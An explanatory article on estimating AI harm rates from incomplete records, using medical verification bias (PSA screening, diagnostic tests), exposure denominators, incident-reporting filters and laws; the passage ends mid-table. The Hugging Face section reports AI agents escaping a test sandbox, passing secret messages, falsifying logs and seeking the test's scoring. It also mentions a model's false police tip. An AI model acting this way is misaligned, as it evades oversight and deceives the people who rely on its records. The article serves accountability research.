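# Estimating how often AI systems cause harm when only detected harms are recorded

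## Verification bias in medicine and its counterpart in AI incident records

Verification bias is a statistical error that arises when investigators check the true outcome in only some cases, and which cases they check depends on a test result or on the outcome itself. The best-known examples come from studies of medical diagnostic tests. If only patients with a worrying scan have a biopsy, figures computed from the biopsied patients alone don't represent everyone who was scanned.

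Counts of the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause include only those that somebody notices and writes down. A chatbot may give dangerous medical advice, or a software agent may delete files it should have left alone, without anyone recording it. The true rate of harm is the number of harms that occurred divided by the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations or agent runs. The recorded rate divides only the detected and recorded harms by the same exposure. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, for almost half a century.

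### How investigators measure a diagnostic test

A diagnostic test sorts patients into those who probably have a condition and those who probably do not. It may be a blood test or a scan, and Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, also include physical examination findings, such as an elbow that will not straighten. Investigators judge the test against a reference standard, the best available check for the condition, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour or an X-ray for a suspected fracture. Many medical papers call this the gold standard, although Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, note that some researchers reserve that name for an error-free check.

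A test's sensitivity is the probability that a patient who has the condition tests positive, and its specificity is the probability that a patient without the condition tests negative. Prevalence is the share of the population that has the condition. To compute any of the three directly, an investigator needs to know every patient's true status.

These measures apply to diagnosis, where the condition is either present or absent at the time of the test. Kohn and colleagues treat prognostic tests separately because an outcome that has not yet happened needs time to develop and depends partly on chance events after the test. The same distinction applies to AI. A careful reader can tell whether a stored conversation contains instructions for making a poison, which is a diagnostic question. Whether the user who received the instructions will hurt somebody next month is a prognostic question, and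 the forecast can draw only on recorded variables.

### Partial and differential verification

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two ways that checking can go wrong. In partial verification, some patients who take the test never receive the reference standard. In differential verification, every patient receives some check, but the type of check varies, usually according to the test result.

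Doctors often have good reasons for not verifying a patient's test result. When a scan for the spread of oesophageal cancer shows no bright spot, there is no target for a biopsy. Angiography, an invasive way of imaging blood vessels, is risky enough that doctors consider it unethical for patients who are unlikely to have a clot in the lung. In one study of early detection of prostate cancer that de Groot and colleagues cite, 145 of 1,000 men qualified for an ultrasound with biopsy, but 54 of the 145 did not have it, for unknown reasons.

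Verification bias can greatly distort a sign's measured accuracy. Kohn and colleagues discuss a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen indicates appendicitis in children. Its investigators used the state of the removed appendix as their reference standard, so all 1,366 children had undergone surgery. The pain was 96% sensitive and 5% specific. These figures mostly reflect how surgeons choose their patients, because children without that pain seldom have surgery. Taken at face value, they would make the pain worthless as a sign, since it was about as common in children in the study without appendicitis as in those with it.

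Bias from differential verification is harder to notice, because the table of results has no empty cells. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, use the example of intussusception, in which one part of a young child's bowel slides into the next and sometimes slides back without treatment. Children with a positive ultrasound had a contrast enema, which shows the problem directly, while most children with a negative ultrasound were only observed. The ultrasound appeared to find 37 of 40 cases, a sensitivity of 93%. Newman and Kohn then suppose that 9 of the 86 observed children had an intussusception that resolved on its own. An enema would have revealed those nine cases, lowering the sensitivity to 37 of 49, or 76%.

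The right check is not always obvious. A pathologist who examines an appendix will find even a small patch of inflamed cells, while follow-up shows whether the patient recovers without an operation. De Groot and colleagues note that recovery may matter more in clinical practice. They advise investigators to report a test's accuracy separately for each reference standard, because pooled results don't measure how well the test detects inflammation or how well it predicts recovery.

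### A worked illustration

Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, gives a hypothetical case of partial verification. Of 1,000 people, 100 are ill. A test flags 80 of the ill and 90 of the 900 healthy, so its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity 90%. Doctors check all 170 flagged people but only 83 of the other 830, and among those 83 they find 2 more who are ill.

| | All ill | All healthy | Ill, among the checked | Healthy, among the checked |
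|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 82 | 171 |

An investigator who uses only the checked people finds that the test flagged 80 of 82 ill people, an apparent sensitivity of 97.6%, and passed 81 of 171 healthy people, an apparent specificity of 47.4%. The calculation omits 18 ill people whom the test missed, which inflates the sensitivity, and 729 healthy people whom the test correctly passed, which greatly lowers the specificity.

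The estimate of how common the illness is depends on the denominator. Doctors checked 253 of the 1,000 people and confirmed that 82 were ill, which is 32.4% of those checked and 8.2% of everyone. The true rate is 10%. Dividing by the number checked overestimates the rate whenever ill people were more likely to be checked. The rate is too low when everyone is counted in the denominator, provided that some ill people went unchecked and the reference standard gives no false positives. Two analysts with the same data can therefore err in opposite directions while both describing their result as the rate of confirmed illness.

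Among the people doctors checked, as in the full data, 47% of those the test flagged are ill and 98% of those it passed are healthy. These proportions match because, in Alonzo's example, the decision to check depended only on the test result, so the 83 unflagged people who were checked are representative of all 830. Counting each of those 83 people ten times can therefore correct the bias.

### Where the idea came from

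Alonzo traces the name "work-up bias" to Ransohoff and Feinstein's 1978 paper, *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, and the name "verification bias" to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Later writers also use "referral bias" and "ascertainment bias". Ransohoff and Feinstein reviewed a series of investigations to learn why so many tests had proved valueless after an optimistic introduction into practice. The two main faults they found were that investigators had tried the tests on too narrow a range of sick and healthy patients and had not kept the reading of the test independent of the diagnosis used to judge it. Begg and Greenes stated the verification problem formally and proposed a correction, which assumes that whether a patient is checked depends only on recorded information.

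The effect can be larger in real data than in the illustration. Alonzo reanalyzes a study of 487 patients who came to an emergency room with chest pain and had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound examination of the heart under strain. Doctors ordered angiography for 62.5% of the patients who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. Among the 78 patients who had angiography, the stress echocardiogram had a sensitivity of 74.1%. The Begg and Greenes correction lowered sensitivity to 24.0% and raised specificity from 65.0% to 94.4%.

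The corrected figures may also be unreliable. Of the 28 patients who had a negative result and an angiogram anyway, 15 had heart disease, and the correction assumes that the disease was just as common in the 379 negative patients who had no angiogram. Those 28 may well have had other signs of illness. Newman and Kohn say that a doctor who orders the definitive test despite a reassuring result generally has another reason for concern. They give the example of a newborn who shows little jaundice but has a blood test because of antibodies that destroy red cells.

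Statisticians call selection for checking ignorable if it depends only on recorded information, because they can then correct for it by reweighting. Selection is non-ignorable if it depends on the unseen outcome, or on its severity, even among cases with the same recorded information. An analyst can adjust for the antibody result if it is in the newborn's file, but not for a doctor's unrecorded hunch that the baby looks unwell.

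### Prostate cancer screening

In prostate cancer screening, researchers first had a biased record, then corrected it statistically, and then checked people who had tested negative. Doctors measure prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, and for many years they recommended a biopsy when the level exceeded about 4 nanograms per millilitre or when a rectal examination felt abnormal. A man with a low PSA and a normal examination had no apparent reason to undergo an invasive procedure. If he had cancer, it was seldom found, so the test seemed to miss almost no cancers.

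Punglia and colleagues tried to correct for verification bias in 2003, using a method described in *Lowdown on PSA levels* (Karr, 2003). They took the records of 6,691 men from a screening study in St. Louis, of whom 705 had undergone a biopsy because of a PSA above 2.6, a suspicious rectal examination, or both. They used the data from those 705 men to build a statistical model relating cancer to PSA level, age, race, family history and examination results, then used the model to simulate biopsy results for the other men. They estimated that the usual PSA threshold of 4.1 missed as many as 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in older men. According to PBS (2003), a threshold of 2.6 would double detection in the younger group to 36% but raise the share of healthy men who had a biopsy from 2% to 6%.

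Punglia and colleagues acknowledged that variables outside their model might affect whether a man had a biopsy and also be related to underlying disease. The selection might therefore have been non-ignorable, and the St. Louis data could not rule that out. The remedy was to biopsy men who had tested negative.

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which tested the drug finasteride, followed 18,882 healthy men at 221 American centres between 1993 and 2003. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Thompson and colleagues, 2005) describes its design. The men were 55 or older and had a PSA of 3.0 or less and a normal rectal examination at the start. They had both tests every year. Doctors recommended a biopsy if the PSA exceeded 4.0 or the examination was abnormal, and after seven years they recommended one to every man not yet diagnosed with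 cancer.

Of the 9,459 men in the placebo group, 2,950 underwent the final biopsy despite never having had a PSA above 4.0 or an abnormal examination. Results published in 2004 showed that 449 of them, or 15.2%, had cancer. The share rose with PSA across the range that doctors had treated as normal, from 6.6% of men at 0.5 or below to 26.9% of men between 3.1 and 4.0, and no PSA level ruled out cancer.

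Because these biopsies included men with unremarkable results, the investigators could estimate sensitivity without relying so heavily on a model. *Sensitivity and specificity of prostate specific antigen*, an analysis of the trial's data, estimates that a cut-off of 4 detects 20.5% of cancers. BMJ's *Study highlights insensitivity of PSA screening* reports that lowering the cut-off from 3.1 to 2.1 raises sensitivity from 32% to 53% but reduces specificity from 87% to 73%. Punglia's correction had implied that the usual threshold catches about 18% of cancers in men under 60 and 35% in older men. These estimates agree only roughly with the trial's, as expected, since the trial admitted only men who began with a low PSA. Both analyses nevertheless suggest that, at the usual threshold, the test misses most of the cancers a biopsy would find.

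Even the trial did not verify every man's status. Doctors could recommend the final biopsy but not require it, and across both arms only 10,182 of the 15,990 men whose status was assessable at seven years had either a confirmed cancer or an end-of-study biopsy. Men who agree to a biopsy after seven years of normal results may differ from men who decline. Some bias remains, though much less than in a study that checks only flagged patients.

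The biopsy results also started an argument about which cancers matter. Of the 449 cancers, 67 were high-grade, meaning the cells looked aggressive under the microscope. High-grade tumours made up 12.5% of the cancers at the lowest PSA levels and 25.0% of those just under the threshold. The cancers that screening would have missed therefore tended to be milder the further the PSA level was below the threshold. Catalona, a co-author of the Punglia study, told Karr that the PSA test "largely detects the larger, more aggressive prostate cancers".

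In *Tips from Other Journals*, Zepf reports a commentator's caution that autopsy studies had already suggested a cancer rate of about 15%, and that cancers at low PSA levels are less likely to be clinically significant. Schröder and Kranse, writing in the journal that published Punglia's study, accepted that uncorrected PSA figures can mislead but warned that a lower threshold would lead to overdiagnosis, the discovery of disease that would never have caused trouble. Catalona countered that about half of men with a PSA between 2.6 and 4.1 passed 4.1 within four years, so many would have needed a biopsy anyway.

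The dispute was more about severity than arithmetic, and severity matters for AI harm too. An auditor who reads thousands of unflagged conversations will probably find harms that the monitors missed, but many of them may be slight. Unless the auditor set a severity scale before counting, nobody can tell whether the corrected rate reflects a serious failure or many trivial ones.

### Thyroid nodules and medical AI

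Developers of medical AI have inherited verification bias from the data they use. In *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, Cortes, Hrabak and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies of thyroid nodules that remain ambiguous after a needle biopsy, and found that verification bias was the most common fault. They rated 31 of the studies at high risk of bias in how patients moved from the test to the reference standard, because only patients who had surgery had their tissue definitively examined. The results left out patients whose doctors chose to watch the nodule, presumably because it looked harmless.

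The count of 31 covers conventional ultrasound and molecular tests as well as AI, so it does not measure how often AI studies go wrong. Cortes and colleagues do expect AI models trained and tested on surgical patients to look better than they would in the wider population that doctors see. None of the 27 model-based studies they scored met the reporting standard for handling missing data, which is where unchecked patients should be reported.

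Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, note that when a model combines several kinds of data, a dataset limited to patients with every measurement may leave out those with low-risk nodules, whom the model might have spared a biopsy. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, note that developers often first validate a deep-learning system on clearly ill patients and clearly healthy controls because such groups are convenient to assemble. They add that performance on these groups may not carry over to ordinary practice.

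### From patients to conversations

The parts of a medical study correspond fairly well to the parts of an AI harm record.

| Study of a diagnostic test | Record of AI harm |
|---|---|
| Patient | Conversation, agent run or other unit of use |
| Illness | Harm |
| Diagnostic test | Flag: a signal from a monitor, classifier, user or journalist that a case may involve harm |
| Biopsy or other reference standard | Careful review of the full record |
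| Prevalence | True rate of harm |
| Patients without a biopsy | Conversations and runs that nobody reviewed |

Suppose that Alonzo's 1,000 people are conversations, that 100 of them involve harm, and that a company reviews only the 170 its monitor flagged. The company confirms 80 harms. It can accurately report that it confirmed harm in 47% of reviewed conversations, or in 8% of all conversations. It will also conclude that its monitor has a sensitivity of 100%, because its calculation leaves out any harm the monitor missed.

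The parallel is closest when an automatic monitor scores every conversation, because each conversation then has a positive or negative result, as each patient does in a well-run study. Complaints and press reports fit less well because their absence is not equivalent to a negative result. A user who does not complain may not have noticed any harm or may have welcomed the harmful answer, and a missing press report may only mean that no journalist saw the conversation.

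A medical rule about blinding also applies to AI audits, with little change. Pavlou and colleagues warn that a reader who knows a test was positive may search the reference examination harder for disease. A reviewer who knows that a monitor flagged a conversation may likewise search it harder for harm, so an audit is more trustworthy if the reviewer can't tell which cases were flagged.

Analysts who want to estimate a rate of AI harm usually work from one of four kinds of record:

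- Deployment logs are the stored conversations and runs of a system in use, together with any flags that monitors raised. They contain uneventful cases as well as harmful ones, so a reviewer can go back and sample what nothing flagged.
- Public incident databases collect individual cases of harm from press coverage and from reports that people submit. Editors decide which cases to admit.
- Red-team findings are failures found by testers who were deliberately looking for failures, often with requests that few ordinary users would make.
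- Company safety reports are a developer's published account of its own tests and incidents. The company chooses which counts to print and what to divide them by.

Two differences limit how much of the medical method transfers to these records. The first is that AI harm often has no agreed reference standard. Pathologists disagree about borderline cases, but they share a definition of cancer and can examine the same tissue. Two careful people can read the same full conversation and disagree about whether a blunt reply harmed a distressed user, and any harm may have happened after the conversation ended.

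A medical test can appear more sensitive than it is when the standard used to judge it misses many of the same cases. Kohn and colleagues describe 212 patients with severe coughing fits, of whom 27 had whooping cough according to a combination of tests. Bacterial culture, the traditional standard, identified only 8 of the 27. A newer genetic test identified 10, a true sensitivity of 37%. Judged against culture alone, however, the genetic test appeared to have a sensitivity of 62.5% (5 of 8 cases), because the two methods tended to miss the same patients. An automatic monitor and a hurried human reviewer could likewise overlook the same subtle harms, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that the monitor detects most harms.

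For conditions that doctors can diagnose only by subjective judgement, Newman and Kohn suggest starting from the decision the test is supposed to inform. This advice also suits AI harm. A regulator considering whether to restrict a product may need a narrower definition of harm than an engineer adjusting a filter, and each should settle the definition before counting starts.

Public AI incident databases also differ from medical studies in having no list of the unaffected. Medical investigators enrol patients before knowing who has the condition, so the total includes even those who are never checked. Kohn and colleagues use a study of spinal abscess to show what can go wrong when patients are chosen after their status is known. Investigators selected 63 patients with an abscess and 126 others with back pain for comparison. Five of the 63 and one of the 126 had a classic combination of three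 symptoms, and the investigators reported that a patient with those symptoms had an 83% chance of an abscess. That figure holds only where one patient in three has an abscess, a proportion the investigators created by choosing two comparison patients for every case.

A public incident database gives an analyst even less, because it has cases but no comparison group. In Alonzo's illustration, the analyst might see some of the 82 confirmed cases, but not the 171 people whom doctors checked and found healthy or the 747 whom nobody checked, and would not know that there were 1,000 people in total. Reweighting cannot help because there are no records of unaffected people to weight. The analyst can calculate a rate only if someone obtains the exposure from another source.

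## Defining the harm, the exposure and the path to a record

An analyst has to define what the exposure is to before looking for an exposure figure. The question "Are AI coding agents dangerous?" has no numerical answer because it doesn't specify which agents, what danger or what period. Medical researchers make vague questions specific with a standard form called PICO, which requires them to name the patient or problem, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar form for AI harm.

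### Writing a countable question

The form has four parts: the Subject (who or what is at risk), the Opportunity (what exposes the subject to the harm), the Risk event (the harm to count) and the Timeframe. The finished question is how many risk events occurred in a given period among subjects that had the opportunity.

Suppose a company worries that its coding agent destroys customers' work. Each calendar quarter, it could take the customers' runs in which the agent had permission to delete files and count those in which it deleted a file that the customer had not asked it to delete and could not restore within a day.

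The subject and the opportunity define the exposure. It should exclude runs in which the agent could only read files, because counting them would lower the rate without making any customer safer. The risk event defines the numerator, and the words "could not restore within a day" set a minimum severity, without which the count would probably be much larger. The company still needs its severity scale for harms above that minimum. The scale might separate the loss of an afternoon's work from the loss of a customer database.

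An insurer might prefer to count customers rather than runs, so that a customer who lost files in six runs counts once. Mengesha and colleagues accept that one harm can support several valid questions, as long as the analyst states the choices openly. They also warn against making a question too detailed. If many recorded incidents match parts of the question but few match all of it, it may be too narrow.

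Their examples include chatbots' responses to users who mention self-harm, and crashes of autonomous vehicles. The vehicles are much easier to study. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls them the one AI domain where the exposure problem largely does not exist, because regulators can obtain data on both crashes and miles driven.

### Three denominators in a hospital

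Santoro's hardest case is the hospital. Hospitals already track adverse events, but according to Santoro no major regulator has established a method for converting those counts into rates. An analyst could divide by any of three quantities:

- Model outputs are all the predictions, risk scores and flags that a system generates, whether or not a clinician sees them. A single stay can trigger hundreds.
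- Assisted decisions are the occasions on which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds to it.
- Patient encounters are the visits or stays in which an AI system was active in any capacity.

The table shows how much the results can differ for a hospital that recorded 40 harms in a year. All the numbers in the table are invented, including the 40.

| Denominator | Number in the year | Harms | Harms per 100,000 |
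|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 40 | 2 |
| Assisted decisions | 100,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 40 | 200 |

The three rates can also change differently over time. If the hospital installs a background model that produces another 2,000,000 outputs, and the numbers of harms and patients stay the same, the rate per output falls by half even though no patient is better off. A vendor that chooses its own denominator therefore has a reason to prefer outputs.

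Counting outputs would suit an engineer comparing two versions of a model, but only if harms can be traced to particular outputs. Santoro says current hospital systems don't support such tracing. Assisted decisions are closer to the point where AI affects care. Hospitals could count them if electronic health records marked AI-informed decisions, but most don't. Encounters are the easiest to approximate, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one. A regulator who needs a figure now will probably have to use encounters, and could also require hospitals to start logging assisted decisions.

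Whatever the denominator, the rate cannot establish that AI caused the harms. Some of the 40 patients might have fared as badly without AI, and finding out how many requires a comparison with unassisted care.

### Six filters between a harm and a public record

The numerator of a harm rate depends on records, and many harms are never recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Greater severity makes an incident more likely to pass most of these filters, though not always.

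People are more likely to detect harm that is sudden and visible. They notice a car crash, but a job applicant whom a biased screening model ranks slightly too low sees no sign of the error. Even an action that reaches an outside authority can go undetected for months. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September.

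Somebody must then recognise that an AI system was involved. Severity has a mixed effect on attribution. A fatal collision brings investigators who examine the driving software, but a death in hospital has many possible explanations, and the patient's illness is the most obvious. Diffuse harms are the hardest to attribute. Suppose a faulty credit-scoring model raises refusals in one postcode from 10 to 12 in every 100 applications. Two of those twelve refusals are due to the fault, but nobody can tell which two. Mengesha and colleagues give a similar example, in which the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

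A record of the harm must also exist and survive. Severity makes this more likely if it triggers a duty to preserve evidence, but may make it less likely if the system that did the damage can also alter its own logs, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026. The medical account of verification bias has no equivalent to this tampering, because a disease cannot alter a patient's records.

Data on cyberattacks suggest how strongly severity can affect disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues use yearly reports from Verizon, which compiles incidents shared by investigators, insurers and police. In the 2025 report, 28% of incidents in the financial sector were confirmed data breaches. Among financial organisations with 1,000 or more employees, the share was about 87%, rising to about 96% a year later. These shares are based on few breaches, 117 and then 50, but large organisations are unlikely to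 be so much worse at stopping attacks. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely that they resolve harmless incidents internally and call in outside investigators mainly after a breach.

Severity can also discourage disclosure. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. Collecting reports from more sources makes the record less dependent on one party's incentives. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others also contribute.

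Whether a disclosed incident enters a database depends largely on press coverage. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, and most of its contributors submit an incident after reading an article about it. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which gathers news automatically, listed 9,218. Both over-represent dramatic events, reports in English and victims who can make themselves heard. The OECD monitor may also count articles about the same event as separate events if they appear more than four days apart, so a death that stays in the news for months could have several entries.

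The last filter is the database's own scope. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm. The harm need not be severe. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, though routine downtime cannot. But the guide normally excludes aggregate claims that can't be broken down into identifiable events, so a study that finds a small harm to a million people may add no incident.

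An incident must pass all six filters to reach the database, so its chance of being recorded is the product of six chances, each measured among the harms that passed the previous filter. If every chance is 80%, about 26% of harms are recorded, compared with about 1.6% if every chance is 50%. A type of harm that is moderately less likely to pass each filter can therefore be almost absent from the database. Mengesha and colleagues expect this to happen most often to slow, subtle and chronic harms, and to those that affect marginalised or remote groups.

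### Reporting laws as a filter set by severity

A law can require disclosure, but only of incidents above a threshold that legislators choose. American rules for autonomous vehicles set a fairly low threshold. Operators must report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash led to an outcome such as a hospital admission, an airbag deployment or a tow-away.

Rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, set higher thresholds. The table compares the main regimes as of December 2026.

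| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies responsible for "high-risk" systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | August 2026 in the Act as passed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU AI Office | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of critical safety incident | January 2026 |
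| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models, to the state | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | January 2027 |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious. The reporting duty in Article 73 may start later than planned, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. An analyst who finds no reports about a product should therefore check whether the duty applied to it yet.

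The text of the California law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists these incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
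- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Legislators narrowed earlier drafts of SB 53 in response to opponents, limiting some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025).

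Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because both periods start at discovery, no deadline applies to an incident that nobody discovers. Members of the public may also report incidents through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the law requires the office to review only developers' reports.

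These records will be of limited use for estimating rates. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, but the law doesn't require the summary to include exposure.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. During an internal cybersecurity test, the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet without authorisation. They left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. Pho (2026) describes the episode in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

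METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced the most detailed outside account with Redwood Research, another research centre. About 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Mission Local describes the aim as essentially stealing the answers to the test. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

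OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in those days, but it provides little evidence of how often anything similar had happened before.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This fits the wording of the law. The provisions on model weights and loss of control require death or injury, and Mission Local reports neither, nor any damage approaching $1 billion.

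The provision on deception comes closest to covering the incident, because the agents falsified logs. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. The incident would still have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

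OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. But EU rules did not require an independent investigation or oblige OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers. A tally of mandatory reports would show one incident in the EU and none in California for the same event.

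A lack of incident reports in California is also hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing happened, that nothing was severe enough to report, that developers failed to detect what happened, or that they failed to report it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

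### Near misses and the case for a high threshold

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and a developer's internal use of its models. Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses may be frequent enough to show which safeguards keep failing, even if catastrophic harms are too rare for their rate to be estimated.

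US federal agencies moved in this direction in October 2026 with voluntary guidance. As Hoefer describes it, the guidance defines incidents to include significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, even when nobody outside the developer is affected. It defines near misses separately and sets up channels for reporting them. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified as an incident.

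Definitions of a near miss differ. Under the AI Incident Database's guide, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near-harm event, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually isn't. Wei and Heim's wording could cover both. An analyst should therefore state which definition applies and keep near misses out of the harm count, since including them would make a developer with vigilant staff look more dangerous than one whose staff don't notice near misses.

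There are good reasons for a high threshold. Each report takes staff time to investigate and write, and the findings in SB 53 include a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Minor reports can also make serious ones harder to spot, which matters to an emergency office that may need to act the same day. A spokesperson for the California office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement the law, treats how to sort incident information as one of the state's main design choices, but also argues that the government must receive enough information on serious incidents.

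These arguments are persuasive against requiring a full report on every near miss within 15 days, but weaker against requiring a count. Developers could report severe harms individually and submit a quarterly tally of lesser incidents and near misses, along with the number of agent runs.

One reason to keep the two channels apart, according to Wei and Heim, is that people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer what went wrong. A system built for learning and one built for accountability therefore often need opposite rules. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbour arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.

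## Calculating the distortion when detection depends on severity

An incomplete record can distort estimates of how severe harms are as well as how many there are. If people notice severe harms more easily than slight ones, severe harms will make up a larger share of the record than of all harms. An analyst can calculate this distortion by giving each severity level its own detection probability.

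### The formula and an illustration

Let p(s) be the rate at which harms of severity s occur, per unit of exposure, and let d(s) be the probability that somebody detects and records a harm of that severity. Then:

- the true rate is the sum of p(s) over all levels;
- the recorded rate is the sum of p(s) × d(s) over all levels;
- the share of the record at level s is p(s) × d(s) divided by the recorded rate.

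The formula assumes that every entry describes a real harm, appears only once and has the right severity.

In the following illustration, which uses invented numbers, a million interactions with an AI system produce 1,000 harms.

| Severity | Harms that occurred | Detection probability | Harms recorded | Share of all harms | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | 5% | 45 | 90% | 55.6% |
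| Moderate | 90 | 30% | 27 | 9% | 33.3% |
| Severe | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1% | 11.1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 8.1% | 81 | 100% | 100% |

The recorded rate is 81 per million, about a twelfth of the true rate. The record includes 9 of the 10 severe harms, but severe harms make up 11.1% of recorded harms and only 1% of all harms, so the typical harm looks worse than it is. The record has five minor harms for each severe one, when there were really ninety.

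The overall detection probability of 8.1% is the average of the three probabilities, weighted by the number of harms at each level. Each level's share of the record equals its true share multiplied by the ratio of its detection probability to that average. For severe harms the ratio is 90% to 8.1%, so their share of the record is about 11 times their true share. If the company had detected 8.1% of harms at every level, its record would contain the same number of harms but in the correct proportions.

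The recorded counts in the table are averages, and chance matters when harms are few. With ten severe harms and a 90% chance of detecting each, the company would record all ten about 35% of the time and seven or fewer about 7% of the time.

If the detection probabilities were known, an analyst could correct the distortion by dividing each count by its detection probability. Errors in these probabilities change the estimate most when detection is rare. If the probability for minor harms were 4% instead of 5%, the same 45 entries would represent 1,125 harms, and if it were 6% they would represent 750. Changing the probability for severe harms from 85% to 95% only lowers the estimate from 10.6 to 9.5. An analyst can therefore be fairly sure about the number of severe harms but still know little about the total.

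The detection probabilities cannot be inferred from the record, because a company with perfect detection and only 81 harms would have an identical one. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count also mixes how likely harms are to be reported with how much the system is used and how often each use causes harm. A better monitor that found 10% of minor harms would add 45 entries to the record without any change in safety.

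### When reweighting can correct the record

Medical researchers correct for verification bias by reweighting the checked cases. This works on AI records only if recorded information explains why reviewers checked some cases and not others. The textbook medical example meets this condition because the decision to check depends only on the test result, so selection is ignorable.

When detection depends on severity, selection is usually non-ignorable. It is ignorable if the log contains traces of severity, such as the number of files an agent deleted, and those traces fully account for the decision to review.

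Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a coding agent completes 10,000 runs with permission to delete files. In 400 runs it deletes many files, and 40 of those runs cause a severe loss. In the other 9,600 it deletes few files, and 160 of those runs cause a minor loss. The log records how many files each run deleted. The table compares two ways the company might come to review a run.

| | Company selects runs by number of deletions | Severe losses also prompt complaints |
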